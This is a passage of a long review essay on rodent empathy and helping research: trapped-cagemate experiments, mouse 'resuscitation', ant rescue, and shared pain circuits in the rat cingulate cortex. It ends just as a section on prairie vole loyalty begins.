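For *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) locked a rat in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam outside the tube. To open the door, the free rat, which nobody had trained to do so, had to push hard enough to tip it over. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. In pilot tests, some rats stopped trying after failing in the first few days. So if a rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway and let either rat open it the rest of the way. These assisted openings did not count.

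Other rats went through the same twelve days without a trapped companion.

| What the free rat found | Rats tested | Rats that became regular openers |
|---|---|---|
| A cagemate locked in the tube | 30 | 23 |
| An empty tube | 20 | 2 |
| A tube holding a toy rat | 8 | 1 |
| An empty tube, and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen | 12 | 2 |

The last group shows that a companion nearby but out of reach is not enough to make a rat try to open the nearest door.

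The rats that learned to open the door took about a week. At first they opened it in several ways and froze when it fell over noisily. Later they nearly always pushed it up with their heads and did not freeze, so they evidently expected it to fall. All six females learned, but about a third of the males did not. The openers had also been quicker to go to the edge of an opened cage in a separate test, so some of the rats that never helped may have been timid rather than indifferent.

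Nine more rats faced two closed tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both equally fast, whereas rats given an empty tube instead of a trapped cagemate opened the chocolate tube much sooner than the empty one. In about half of the trials, the freed companion got some of the chocolate, 1.5 chips on average, although the free rats could easily have eaten all five. Some later accounts overstate this result. Chen, Han and Yin (2023) write in *Why help others?* that most of the rats freed their companion before getting the food. The original figures show only that the rats valued freeing a cagemate about as much as chocolate, and the companion may have taken the chips itself.

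Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". A rat could do this through emotional contagion alone, by catching its companion's distress and wanting to be rid of it, or out of empathic concern, because it wants its companion to feel better. The experiment does not distinguish between these motives, and critics doubt that distress motivates the rats at all.

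### Company as the reward

Rats like company, so they might free a trapped cagemate for companionship. To test this explanation, the 2011 team rebuilt the arena so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate compartment. Nine rats that had already learned to free their cagemates kept doing so for weeks, even though they could not join them afterwards. The same rats eventually stopped opening the tube when it was empty.

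All nine, however, had first spent twelve days learning that an open door led to company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with rats that had no such training. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), which Silberberg co-wrote, reports that these rats did not keep opening the door when it let the companion out into a more distant chamber. If they had wanted to relieve its distress, the distance should not have mattered. Silberberg's team therefore preferred to explain all the results by the pursuit of company. They appealed to Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one can explain its behaviour.

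Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, found that habit can do much to keep a trained rat opening doors for weeks. They let rats free companions over many sessions, then gave the eight best openers twelve sessions with an empty box. The rats opened it as readily as before. Rats that started with an empty box or a toy rat hardly ever opened it, and did only modestly better once the box held a live companion. Silva's team thinks that a trapped companion gets the learning started, after which the task may become rewarding in itself.

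Habit alone doesn't explain why rats open the door. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats learned to open the door before any companion was involved, yet they still opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty tube. The companion therefore strengthened a response they had already learned, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they were motivated by the prospect of company or a wish to help.

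Silva and colleagues doubt that company is the main motive, because rats that opened the box quickly did not then spend more time with the companion they had released. This is rather weak evidence, since a rat could open the box for company and be satisfied with a brief sniff. Heslin and Brown reported more direct evidence in 2021. They offered rats social contact and the chance to help at the same time, and found no preference for helping. That is hard to reconcile with a strong urge to relieve distress, but a weak one is still possible.

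### Whether the tube is unpleasant

The distress explanation also assumes that the trapped rat is distressed. In the 2011 experiment, about 15% of the recordings made with a trapped cagemate contained alarm calls, compared with 3–5% of those made with an empty tube or a toy. On the first day, the trapped rat made nearly all of the calls. But Nugroho and colleagues point out that researchers have long disputed whether these calls indicate distress. They also cite a study by Kalamari and colleagues in which free rats helped less when there were more calls.

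Rats live in burrows, so they may find a tube attractive. In 2020 Hachiga, Silberberg and colleagues locked rats in the kind of tube used in 2011, let them out after ten minutes and closed the door behind them. The rats learned to press a lever to get back in, and pressed it sooner as the sessions went on. Animals don't normally work to return to a place they hate, so the rats probably didn't hate the tube.

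Nugroho's team followed this up with dwarf hamsters and rats. They shut eight rats in a tube for most of a 20-minute session on four or five days, while eight others could enter and leave freely. In a final session with the door open, the previously trapped rats spent 18% of their time in the tube and the others 38%. The tube took up 6.6% of the floor, so both groups sought it out. The team concludes that confinement of this kind does not distress rodents.

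Their own figures make this less certain. The trapped rats spent half as much time in the tube as the free ones, which could be chance in groups of eight, but they also took about three times as long to enter it, which probably was not chance. Hamsters that had been through the same treatment did not seek out the inside of the tube. They were in it in 8 of 120 photographs, slightly below the 9.8 expected by chance, while hamsters that had never been confined were in it in 44. The team suggests that the animals had grown bored with the tube, but hamsters with free access to one showed no loss of interest over five sessions. The trapped animals also had little reason to learn to stay out, because the experimenters put them in after a minute or two if they didn't enter by themselves.

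Perhaps a rat likes being in a tube but dislikes being unable to leave. That would explain why confinement reduced the attraction without eliminating it, and why Hachiga's rats pressed the lever. It would also mean that the trapped rat's distress is mild. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) still classes the task among those that cause stress or fear, though as milder than tasks with electric shocks.

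Kalamari's team had first tried a cylinder so tight that the rat inside could not turn round. The trapped rat struggled, urinated and defecated in distress. The free rats kept away from the cylinder and did not press the lever that would have released it. Nugroho's team takes this as evidence against empathy. It counts against reliable empathic concern, but strong emotional contagion might produce the same behaviour, since a frightened rat tends to retreat.

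The results from mice are also hard to interpret, because mice seem to be interested in the tube itself. In *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes*, Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019) closed the tubes with paper lids and taught each mouse to gnaw its way out. About 70% of the mice then learned to gnaw a cagemate free, and they left empty tubes shut. After freeing a companion, they often climbed into the tube themselves. Hungry mice opened a tube of food before a companion's tube. The mice freed strangers as quickly as cagemates. By contrast, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* that rats free strangers only from strains they have lived with.

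The team looked into this in a second paper, *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019). Mice spent time near a clear tube with a ball of yarn inside but did not open it. When white tape hid the yarn, they opened the tube as fast as they opened one holding a cagemate. When two cagemates were trapped, mice freed the first, settled down in its empty tube and took a long time to free the second. A mouse trying to rescue both would probably not have stopped in the first tube. The freed mouse's presence does not seem to have caused the delay, because two free mice opened a third mouse's tube as quickly as one did alone.

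Curiosity about the contents would explain why the mice opened the taped tube, but not why they opened a clear one when they could already see or smell who was in it. They also left clear tubes shut when these were empty or held yarn, so a tube alone is not enough to make them open it. Ueno and colleagues conclude that the mice are drawn to the cagemate and to the place where it has been. They also gave some mice oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding that can strengthen responses to others' distress, but it had no effect on how fast the mice opened the tube. This result adds little, since they injected the oxytocin into the abdomen and too little may have reached the brain. The experiments do show, however, that how often mice open a tube is not enough to measure their concern for the animal inside.

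### Rats in water

In 2015 Nobuya Sato and colleagues put a rat in a pool of water and gave its cagemate, on dry ground, a door to open. The cagemates learned to open the door and became faster at it. They seldom opened it for a companion that was trapped but dry, although a dry companion offers just as much social contact. This counts against the social-contact explanation. The experiment also avoids the dispute over whether tubes are unpleasant, because nobody doubts that rats dislike being soaked.

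Critics replied that the free rat might want to reach the water or be curious about a companion behaving oddly. Chen and colleagues describe a follow-up in which rats in a maze could go to a companion in a wet box or one in a dry box, and preferred the companion in the wet box. All of these explanations predict that preference, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

*Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction* (Cox and Reichel, 2019) reports a better test. Cox and Reichel added a second dry compartment, so that when the free rat pulled a chain, the soaked rat escaped to a place where the two could not touch. The free rats kept pulling the chain, sooner and sooner. They became slower when the wet compartment was empty or held a toy rat. If they were after the water, they should not have slowed down. When the chain became harder to pull, they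 helped much less.

This is the best evidence that rats will help for some reason other than company. It conflicts with the results from Silberberg's untrained rats, but the two experiments differed in how unpleasant the victim's situation was, which should matter if distress motivates the helper. Newen and colleagues also cite this evidence against the view that rats want only company.

### Whose distress the rat relieves

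Even a rat that responds to distress may only be trying to feel better itself. Psychologists test for this motive in people by letting them leave. Someone who is only upset by the sight of suffering can go, but someone who cares about the sufferer has a reason to stay. Chen's team describes a version for rats, with a dark room next to the arena. Rats took longer to free the trapped companion when they could enter the dark room than when it was shut. This fits the selfish motive, but rats like the dark, so the room may have tempted them whether or not they were upset.

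In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The treated rats freed their cagemates less than untreated ones did, yet they still opened a tube that held chocolate, so they weren't too drowsy to open the door. A rat seems to have to be somewhat upset before it will help. Too much stress also reduces helping. Among undrugged rats, those whose stress hormone rose most in the presence of a trapped companion helped least, which fits the behaviour of the rats that kept away from the tight cylinder.

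The midazolam result is hard to explain if rats want only company, unless the drug also makes company less attractive. But it doesn't show that the rat is concerned for its companion, because a rat that opens the door to calm itself would also stop if a drug calmed it. As Rowlands and Monsó argued about the monkey that went hungry, such distress could still be a form of concern if it were about the companion, but the drug experiment didn't measure whether it was.

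What happens after a rescue also affects whether a rat helps again. In *The bystander effect in rats*, Havlik, Vieira Sugano and colleagues (2020) added other rats that had been drugged so that they couldn't help. The free rat helped less in their company if they were of a familiar strain. It was as interested as usual at first, but it seemed to find opening the door less rewarding and so was less inclined to do it again. A reinforcement learner would behave this way, whether its reward was company, relief or its companion's recovery.

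### Mice that revive unconscious companions

In the tube and water experiments, the helper rat has to learn to open a door, and it learns over days in which its efforts succeed. Early in 2025, three teams reported that mice try to revive unconscious companions without training. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* likens this behavior to first aid.

In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Wenjian Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put an anaesthetised mouse into another mouse's home cage. The awake mouse sniffed and groomed it, then licked its eyes, bit at its mouth and pulled out its tongue. It did the same to a companion that had just died, but seldom to one that was active or apparently asleep. The rougher actions started only after the partner had been unresponsive for some time, and stopped when the partner began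 to move.

According to ScienceAlert, the awake mice pulled out their partner's tongue in half of all cases, and the partners were up and walking much sooner than anaesthetised mice left alone. Live Science's *Mice administer 'first-aid' to friends* adds that mice bit and pulled more when they had spent more time with the partner beforehand, and that these partners recovered faster. The effect of familiarity is consistent with empathy, which often favours familiar individuals, but mice may also be less wary of putting their faces close to a mouse they know.

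In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* (2025), Fangmiao Sun, Ye Emily Wu and Weizhe Hong report similar behaviour in mice, which groomed a sedated partner's face and mouth intensely and so sped its recovery. They traced the behaviour to the medial amygdala, a region deep in the brain that handles social signals, where neurons responded differently to sedated and awake partners. Silencing a group of inhibitory neurons there with light made the mice groom the partner's head less, and activating them made the mice groom it more.

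The third team, Peng Cao and colleagues, worked out why the treatment helps. Pulling the tongue stimulates a nerve pathway to the locus coeruleus, a small arousal centre in the brainstem, and blocking this pathway removed the benefit. This shows that the treatment aids recovery, but it doesn't explain why the other mouse gives it. Evolution could have favoured mice that chew on the mouths of limp relatives because this woke the relatives, without any mouse aiming to wake them.

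The social-contact explanation fits the reviving experiments poorly if it means that mice want a responsive companion. An unconscious mouse cannot play, groom back or follow another mouse about, so a mouse that wanted ordinary company should prefer a partner that is awake. Waking the partner would bring that company back, but this is a weaker explanation for mice that had never woken another and so had no chance to learn that it does, and it fails for dead partners, which cannot be woken. An inborn drive to touch and groom other mice remains a good explanation, since an unconscious mouse never pulls away.

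Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, suggests that Wenjian Sun's mice may have responded to how their partners were lying rather than to their loss of consciousness. The experimenters had laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, but the sleeping ones on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, either at rest or among other mice. The odd posture could draw the awake mouse to the other's exposed mouth, and it might then groom whatever it found there, including the tongue. Mice often sniff each other's mouths anyway, since they learn from the smell what others have been eating.

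Arakawa's explanation also accounts for why the treatment stops when the partner revives, since a mouse that wakes up turns over. Laying a sleeping mouse on its back and an unconscious one on its belly could test this explanation. The measurements were also crude. The software measured grooming as time in contact with the partner's face, and some of the mouth contact may have been only snouts touching.

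Wenjian Sun's team also found that a mouse's oxytocin-producing neurons were more active near an unconscious partner than near an active one, even when a wire mesh separated the two mice. Arakawa wonders why a motionless mouse behind a mesh should have this effect, and notes that oxytocin is known to make mice approach and investigate others. If it brings a mouse close to a partner lying face up, the mouth contact may follow without any wish to help. Arakawa adds that mice also attack and eat one another, so anyone who credits them with an intention to rescue should be ready to credit them with an intention to murder.

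The comparison with murder is unfair in one respect, because people also rescue and kill. But the main objection stands for now, and Ueno's first study also supports it. Mice gnawed a cagemate free just as quickly when it was anaesthetised as when it was awake. An anaesthetised mouse doesn't call or struggle, so visible distress can't be necessary for this kind of rescue, although Ueno's team notes that mice may also detect distress by smell.

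### Ants that dig out their nest-mates

Some ants rescue one another more precisely than rats do. In 2009 Elise Nowbahari and colleagues tied an ant down with a nylon thread and partly buried it in sand. Its nest-mates dug away the sand, pulled at its legs and bit at the thread. They did not do this for ants from another colony or for anaesthetised nest-mates. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (2021), a review of rescue in ants, says that the rats in the 2011 experiment behaved very similarly when they circled the tube, dug at it and bit it.

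Few people think the ants feel for one another, and Newen's team did not count such rigid helping as empathy. A chemical signal from the trapped ant could be enough to trigger the digging, which would also explain why the ants ignored anaesthetised nest-mates. Rescue can therefore be accurate, demanding and directed at the actual cause of the trouble without empathy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used this comparison in *Pro-sociality without empathy* (2012), a reply to the rat experiment. They asked why rescue should count as evidence of shared feeling in rats when nobody reads it that way in ants. In their view, researchers who want to show empathy must show that the helper represents the other's emotional state and acts to improve it. One way to test for such a goal is to change the value of the outcome. If a rat learned that its companion preferred to be in the tube, it would leave the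 door shut if it was trying to improve the companion's state, but would still open it if it had merely formed a habit of opening doors.

Although both rats and ants rescue companions, the rats' behaviour suggests a flexible motive with some emotion behind it, which meets the definition of a social emotion better than the ants' digging does. Rats took about a week to learn to open the door, changed their method as they learned, and gave up when they got nothing for it. In at least one experiment, an anti-anxiety drug made them help less. Blystad (2021), in *An opinion on the interpretation of social release in rats*, notes that helping can exist without empathy. This applies to rats as much as ants, but it shows only that rescuing a companion does not prove empathy.

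### Rats that have been in the water themselves

None of these experiments measured a self-model, but some bear on the idea that an animal understands another's trouble by using what it knows of its own. Sato's team found that rats that had previously been in the water learned to free a soaked companion faster than rats that had not. We would expect this if rats use their own distress to respond to another's.

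Time in the pool might help for simpler reasons, however. A rat that has been there knows the apparatus and has seen the door open from the other side. It has also learned to associate the place with something unpleasant, and could be frightened there without noticing how its companion felt. Silva's team looked for a similar benefit in rats that had been shut in the box before they became liberators, and found none. The comparison was unfair because their rats were already opening the box on the first day and had little room to improve. Ueno gave every mouse practice inside the tube, so there were no inexperienced mice to compare.

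A suitable control would be a rat that had learned how the apparatus works from the wet side without getting wet. If it helped as quickly as a rat that had been soaked, familiarity would explain the benefit. If it was slower, the experience of being wet would have contributed something, and the reuse argument would have some support in rodents.

The midazolam experiment resembles the one in which people took a pill they believed was a painkiller. In both, a treatment that blunted the subject's own feelings also blunted the response to another's. But the human volunteers could report their own pain and their empathy separately, while the rat experiment measured only whether the rats opened the door. So the drug might have reduced distress they had caught from their companion, or it might have made them less attentive to companions in general.

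Even if a rat draws on its own distress when it frees a companion, it may not know that the distress began with the companion. Keysers and Gazzola regard this as an open question for rodents. We can't settle it by seeing whether a rat opens the door, because a rat that mistakes its companion's fear for its own, and has learned that the fear goes away when the door falls, will open it just as quickly as a rat that knows its companion is the one afraid.

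## Rodents that react to others' pain

Researchers have also recorded from one animal's brain while another was in pain, because watching rats open doors is not enough to determine how they respond to a companion's distress. If an animal understands another's state by reusing the brain circuits for its own, some of the cells that respond to its own pain should also respond when another animal is hurt.

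### Rats that stop pressing and mice that writhe

In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food, and found that they pressed less when a rat next to them was getting electric shocks. Later accounts disagree about whether the lever caused the shocks. According to Chen, Martínez and Cheng (2018), in *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, it did, so a rat could spare its neighbour by not pressing. *The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models* describes a rat that only watches. Such a rat might press less because fear has reduced its appetite, which would be emotional contagion at most.

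Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006), in *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*, injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which hurts the belly and makes a mouse writhe. A mouse writhed more if the mouse beside it had also been injected, but only if the two were cagemates. The effect depended on seeing the other mouse. Watching a cagemate in pain also changed how sensitive mice were to a different kind of pain, and copying the cagemate's movements could not explain that change.

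Keysers and Gazzola give another reason to think that rodents catch the feeling rather than copy the behaviour. An animal that copies a movement usually does so soon after seeing it. Mice whose partners writhe a lot also writhe a lot, but not at the same moments. Rats that see another rat jump at a shock do not jump themselves.

### Cells that respond to both

Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats. They chose this region, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, because it is involved in human empathy for pain. Two to three weeks before the main experiment, they gave each rat footshocks together with a tone. They gave the shocks because rats that have never felt one react only weakly to another rat's, and they added the tone so that it would later frighten the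 rat without hurting it.

Each rat then went through three situations. In the first, it sat on a platform and watched another rat receive footshocks. As a control, the team sometimes sent the shock to a grid beside the other rat, so the equipment ran as usual without hurting it. In the second, the rat was alone and felt a heat laser on its paws or tail, strong enough to make it pull away. The team used a laser because shocks would have disturbed the recording, and sometimes aimed it to miss as a control. In the third, the rat was alone again and heard the tone. For the last ten rats, the team also tested weaker shocks to the other animal and a weaker laser that seemed not to hurt.

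The team could follow 84 cells through all three situations. Of these, 59 responded more to the other rat's strong shock than to the shock that missed it. The table sorts those 59 cells by what else they responded to.

| Response to the rat's own experience | Cells |
|---|---|
| Painful laser but not the tone | 25 |
| Tone but not the painful laser | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

28 of the 59 cells responded to the rat's own pain as well as to the other rat's. If the overlap had been accidental, with each cell having a 5% chance of passing the test for the laser, about three cells would have responded to both.

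The same cells can respond to both kinds of pain without representing them in the same way. To test this, Carrillo and colleagues trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the firing of 69 cells. When they gave it the firing from the laser sessions, without further training, its estimates correlated 0.66 with the strength of the laser. A program trained on the laser sessions estimated the strength of the shock poorly, with a correlation of only 0.13. When the team used just the 11 suitable cells that responded to both kinds of pain, the programs worked in both directions.

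The difference arises because the first program relied on seven cells that also carried information about the rat's own pain, while the second relied on four cells that carried no information about the other rat's pain. The cells that best registered the other rat's pain were thus part of the rat's own pain system, but not every cell in that system registered the other rat's pain.

### Pain, fear or excitement

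The shock that missed the other rat and the laser beam that missed the observer show that the cells were not just responding to equipment noise. The cells fired most in the first second after the shock, when the other rat squeaked and jumped, so the squeak, the jump or both probably triggered them. But the cells were not just detecting squeaks, because many of them also responded when the laser hit the observer, which did not make it squeak like that.

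The tone was meant to separate pain from fear, and it did so fairly well. Only three cells responded to every stimulus. Of the 28 cells that responded to both rats' pain, 23 fired more for the laser than for the tone. A cell that signalled threat in general should have fired similarly for both.

General arousal is harder to rule out. The laser causes immediate pain, whereas the tone only warns of it, so the cells may respond to how urgent an event is. Carrillo and colleagues also recorded responses to the tone a day after the other two situations, when some cells could have drifted away from the probe. They acknowledge both problems and ask for tests with events that are as striking as pain but do not hurt. Until someone runs those tests, "pain cells" is a reasonable but uncertain name.

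In a second experiment, the team temporarily silenced the cingulate in six rats with a drug, muscimol, and gave eight others salt water. The rats given muscimol froze much less than the others when another rat received shocks, but froze just as much at the tone, so they could still feel fear and freeze. Muscimol silences every cell it reaches, however, so the result doesn't prove that the reduced freezing came from silencing the cells that respond to both kinds of pain.

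The silencing experiment also did not include the laser, so we don't know whether the drug dulled the rats' own pain. It should have if rats use one system for their own pain and the pain of others. The human experiment with placebo painkillers is better on this point, because one treatment reduced both people's own pain and their empathy.

### Pain and relief that pass between mice

In *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia*, Smith, Walcott and colleagues (2017) took alcohol away from mice that had been drinking it, which made them more sensitive to pain. Bystander mice that lived alongside them also became more sensitive. As the title indicates, the anterior cingulate cortex contributed to the increased sensitivity in both groups.

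*Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain* (Smith, Asada and Malenka, 2021) reports that healthy mice became more sensitive to pressure after an hour with a cagemate that had painful inflammation. Mice that spent time with a mouse on morphine gained some of the drug's painkilling effect. Alarm at a companion's odd behaviour is unlikely to explain this reduced sensitivity to pain.

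The same team raised or lowered activity in the cingulate's connections to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward and motivation. This changed how readily a mouse acquired its companion's pain. The transfer of relief also depended on these connections. According to a summary of the work by Smith, the transfer of fear required connections from the cingulate to the amygdala. A single alarm signal would not need separate routes for pain and fear, so this finding makes the arousal explanation of the rat recordings less likely. However, the experiments involved different species and different kinds of pain.

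More recent work has extended the idea to the insula, a region that tracks the condition of the body. *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex* (2026) sets out an "interoceptive simulation hypothesis", in which the brain first processes signs of another's pain or disgust in its sensory and emotional regions, then maps them onto the observer's representation of its own body. In this account, the back of the insula represents the body's basic states, the middle combines these with what the animal perceives in others, and the front produces a simulated state and sends it to regions including the cingulate. If this is right, the mapping uses something closer to a model of the animal's own body than to a set of pain cells.

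### Rats that switch levers

The recorded rats could do nothing about the other rat's pain. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) adapted Church's lever experiment to give rats a choice. Each rat could get a sucrose pellet by pressing either of two levers, one of which was harder to push. Once a rat had shown a preference, the team wired its preferred lever to shock a second rat in the next compartment. Most of the rats pressing the levers had received four shocks themselves beforehand.

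The table gives the number of rats in each group that clearly switched levers.

| Condition | Rats | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks the neighbour | 24 | 9 |
| Neither lever shocks anyone | 14 | 1 |
| Neighbour gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 8 | 0 |
| Shock lever pays two pellets, the other one | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever pays three pellets, the other one | 11 | 0 |
| Neighbour is a stranger | 12 | 2 |
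| Rat has never had a shock itself | 14 | 2 |

The third row shows that fright alone does not make a rat change levers, a point that accounts of Church's experiment left open. These rats' neighbours received the same sequence of shocks as the neighbours of rats that switched, and were about as distressed, but the shocks did not depend on what the rat did, and the rats carried on as before. To change levers, a rat has to connect the shock with what it has just done.

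Most rats did not switch even when they could have prevented the shock with little sacrifice. They changed levers as readily as the switchers did when the team offered three pellets for doing so, so habit alone does not explain their behaviour. The nine switchers used the harmful lever 25% to 80% less, and in the first session they were slow to fetch their food after shocking the neighbour. Neither the loudness of the neighbour's squeaks nor how much it froze predicted which rats would switch, so the difference seems to lie in how the rat with the lever reacts.

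Rats given muscimol to silence the cingulate did not shift away from the harmful lever, while rats given salt water did. The team also tested a few of the muscimol rats with food. These rats could still change levers for extra pellets, but there were too few of them to rule out a modest loss of flexibility. Because the drug was active in every session, the region might matter for noticing the neighbour's pain, for learning which lever causes it or for choosing between the levers.

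A later version of the task by Hess and colleagues made animals choose between a lever that gave food and shocked the neighbour and a lever that did neither. Charron and colleagues report that females in this version tended to give more shocks than males. Hernandez-Lallement's team had found no sex difference, so it may appear only when sparing the neighbour means going without food.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues think a selfish motive could fully explain the rats' behaviour, with each rat avoiding the lever because its neighbour's reaction is unpleasant, perhaps frightening. They do not claim that the rats are altruistic. Rats also change levers to avoid loud noise or bright light. An older experiment that Chen and colleagues describe in *Why help others?* also supports this explanation. Rats learned to press a bar to help a rat that hung screaming from a harness, but they also pressed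 a bar to switch off a recording of screams when there was no rat to help.

Reward learning and reused circuits work together here. The animals that switched changed most in the first session, when the neighbour's pain was a surprise, which is when a reward learner should change most. Such a learner treats another's squeal as a penalty. Its reward function need not include the neighbour's welfare, as long as squeals activate its own pain system and it avoids whatever does so.

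### An inborn match or a learned one

If squeals activate a rat's own pain cells, evolution may have built in the connection. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, treats the perception–action model, which Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002, as the most prominent version of this view. In the model, perceiving another's state automatically activates one's own representation of that state, which then triggers or prepares the bodily responses that go with it. The evolutionary argument is that parents that responded to distress with distress rather than aggression looked after their young better, and animals that caught their companions' fear learned of danger sooner.

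Heyes argues that animals learn to match others' expressions of emotion with their own feelings, an account she calls learned matching. A rat that hurts itself hears its own squeak as it feels the pain. Its brain links the two, as it would link any two things that regularly occur together. When it later hears another rat squeak, the link activates its pain system. An animal cannot see its own posture when it is afraid, but it can learn what fear looks like when something frightens its whole group at once. Heyes does not deny that genes affect how empathic an animal is, but she argues that no one has shown they produce the match itself.

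The perception–action model and learned matching both hold that another's pain activates the observer's own pain system, so both predict the cells that Carrillo's team found. The perception–action model mainly concerns what happens when an animal perceives another's state, while learned matching concerns how the animal came to work that way. One could accept both by giving up the idea that the match is inborn.

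The effect of familiarity does little to decide between the two explanations. De Waal and Preston take stronger reactions to familiar animals as a sign that empathy evolved for close relationships. Heyes replies that learning would also produce stronger reactions to cagemates, because they are the animals a rodent has most often been frightened alongside. Neither explanation fits all the results. On average, rats switched levers for strangers about as much as for cagemates. Martin, Hathaway and colleagues found in 2015 that reducing social stress led to contagion of pain between strangers, in mice and in people. Those strangers must already have had whatever connects another's pain to their own, but stress had been masking it.

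Langford's mice are hard to explain by the simplest version of learned matching, because they had to see their partner and a mouse cannot see itself writhe. They would have had to learn the match from companions that were in pain at the same time as they were. The spread of pain relief is even harder to explain this way, because it is not obvious what a mouse on morphine does that its companion could have learned to associate with relief from its own pain. An inborn match does not easily explain this either, since mice did not evolve with morphine, but mice born with one could at least respond to whatever signs other mice normally give when pain subsides.

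### What a rat learns from its own shocks

Rats that have had shocks themselves freeze more when another rat receives one. Heyes takes this as evidence for learning, and states that rodents show this contagious fear only if they have had shocks before. The lever experiment gives her claim some support. Two of the 14 rats that had never had a shock switched, which could be chance. But the inexperienced rats differed clearly from the experienced ones only in the first session, and the team advises caution about the result.

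The perception–action model can also explain why experience matters. If an animal understands another's shock by activating its own representation of being shocked, an animal that has never felt a shock has little to activate. The finding therefore does not favour either theory. To distinguish them, researchers have to vary the kind of experience the animal has.

In one such comparison, cited by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, earlier shocks increased a rat's freezing when another rat was shocked, but a forced swim, which is also stressful, did not. This rules out the explanation that any bad experience leaves a rat jumpy. Fear of a particular place is not the whole explanation either. Most of the lever-pressing rats had received their shocks in the compartment where the neighbour later sat, but those paired with strangers had received theirs elsewhere and still shifted away from the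 harmful lever on average.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest a sharper test. On their account, cells that fire together strengthen their connections, so a rat must hear itself squeak and jump while in pain before another's squeaks can activate its pain cells. The laser hurts but does not make rats squeak in this way. A rat whose only previous pain came from the laser should therefore react less to another's shock than a rat that has been shocked. The perception–action model seems to imply that having felt pain is enough, in which case the two rats should react almost equally. A defender of the model could reply that a burn and a shock are different states, so the comparison would work best with a laser and a shock that hurt about equally.

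Cruz, Heinemans and colleagues argued in 2019 that another rat's freezing becomes a sign of danger because the observer once froze while receiving shocks itself. Their conclusion favours learning, at least for this cue. It resembles Heyes's account of squeaks, except that the rat learns from its own freezing rather than its own squeaks.

Learned matching depends on associative learning, which occurs in every major group of animals, including invertebrates. Heyes therefore expects emotional contagion wherever animals express emotions, detect them in others and often have them at the same time as others. Her examples include ants, which Newen's team excluded. If she is right, contagion should be common among animals that do not model themselves, and finding it in a species should barely raise the odds that the species has a self-model.

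### Whose pain the rat represents

A squeak that activates a rat's pain cells doesn't identify which rat is hurt. If the rat learned to associate squeaks with pain by hearing its own, it learned this when it was the one in pain, so the association alone doesn't distinguish another rat's pain from its own.

A rat that sees another in pain may be learning about its own danger. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* (2019) treats a companion's behaviour as evidence about danger. Rodents freeze when another animal receives a shock, and they freeze less at a frightening sound when a companion stays calm. On this reading, activity in the observer's pain cells means roughly that the observer could be shocked next. Carrillo's team propose testing this by making the observer's surroundings safer and recording the cells. If the cells respond less, they probably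 represent the observer's own risk, and if they respond as before, they probably represent the other's distress. The recorded rats froze unusually little, perhaps because the setting no longer reminded them of their own shocks. Their cells still responded strongly, which slightly favours the view that the cells represent the other's distress.

Some cells responded to the rat's own pain but not to the other rat's, and 20 of the 59 cells responded to the other rat's shock but to neither the laser nor the tone. A later stage of processing that received signals from all these cells could work out whose pain it was. This does not show that any part of the rat's brain does so, and the program that estimated the strength of the pain was not designed to identify whose it was.

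*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* reports an experiment in which a sound signalled to a rat whether pressing a lever would bring food alone, food and a shock to itself, or food and a shock to the rat across the divider. The rats held back more when the shock was for themselves than when it was for the other rat. They would do this if they labelled pain as their own or another's, but also if they felt a strong pain in one case, caught a weaker version in the other, and avoided each according to how unpleasant it was.

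Together, the experiments give good evidence that rodents respond to others' pain partly with circuits for their own pain. But inferring a self-model from these circuits is now harder to justify. If a self-model requires only cells that register the rat's pain and influence its choices, then the rat's own pain already showed that it had one, and its empathy adds no further evidence. If a self-model also requires distinguishing self from other, then finding the same cells active when the rat is in pain and when another rat is cannot show that it has one.

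## Prairie voles, rats and loyalty to particular others

Wagner expected that learners living with others might develop loyalty as well as empathy, but an animal that rescues whoever is in the trap is not showing loyalty. Prairie voles, small rodents from North America, are a better example of it. Adults pair off, often for life, and both parents look after the young. Neuroscientists have studied these pairs for decades and now know a fair amount about how a vole comes to prefer one other vole and what maintains that preference.

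### Measuring loyalty in a vole

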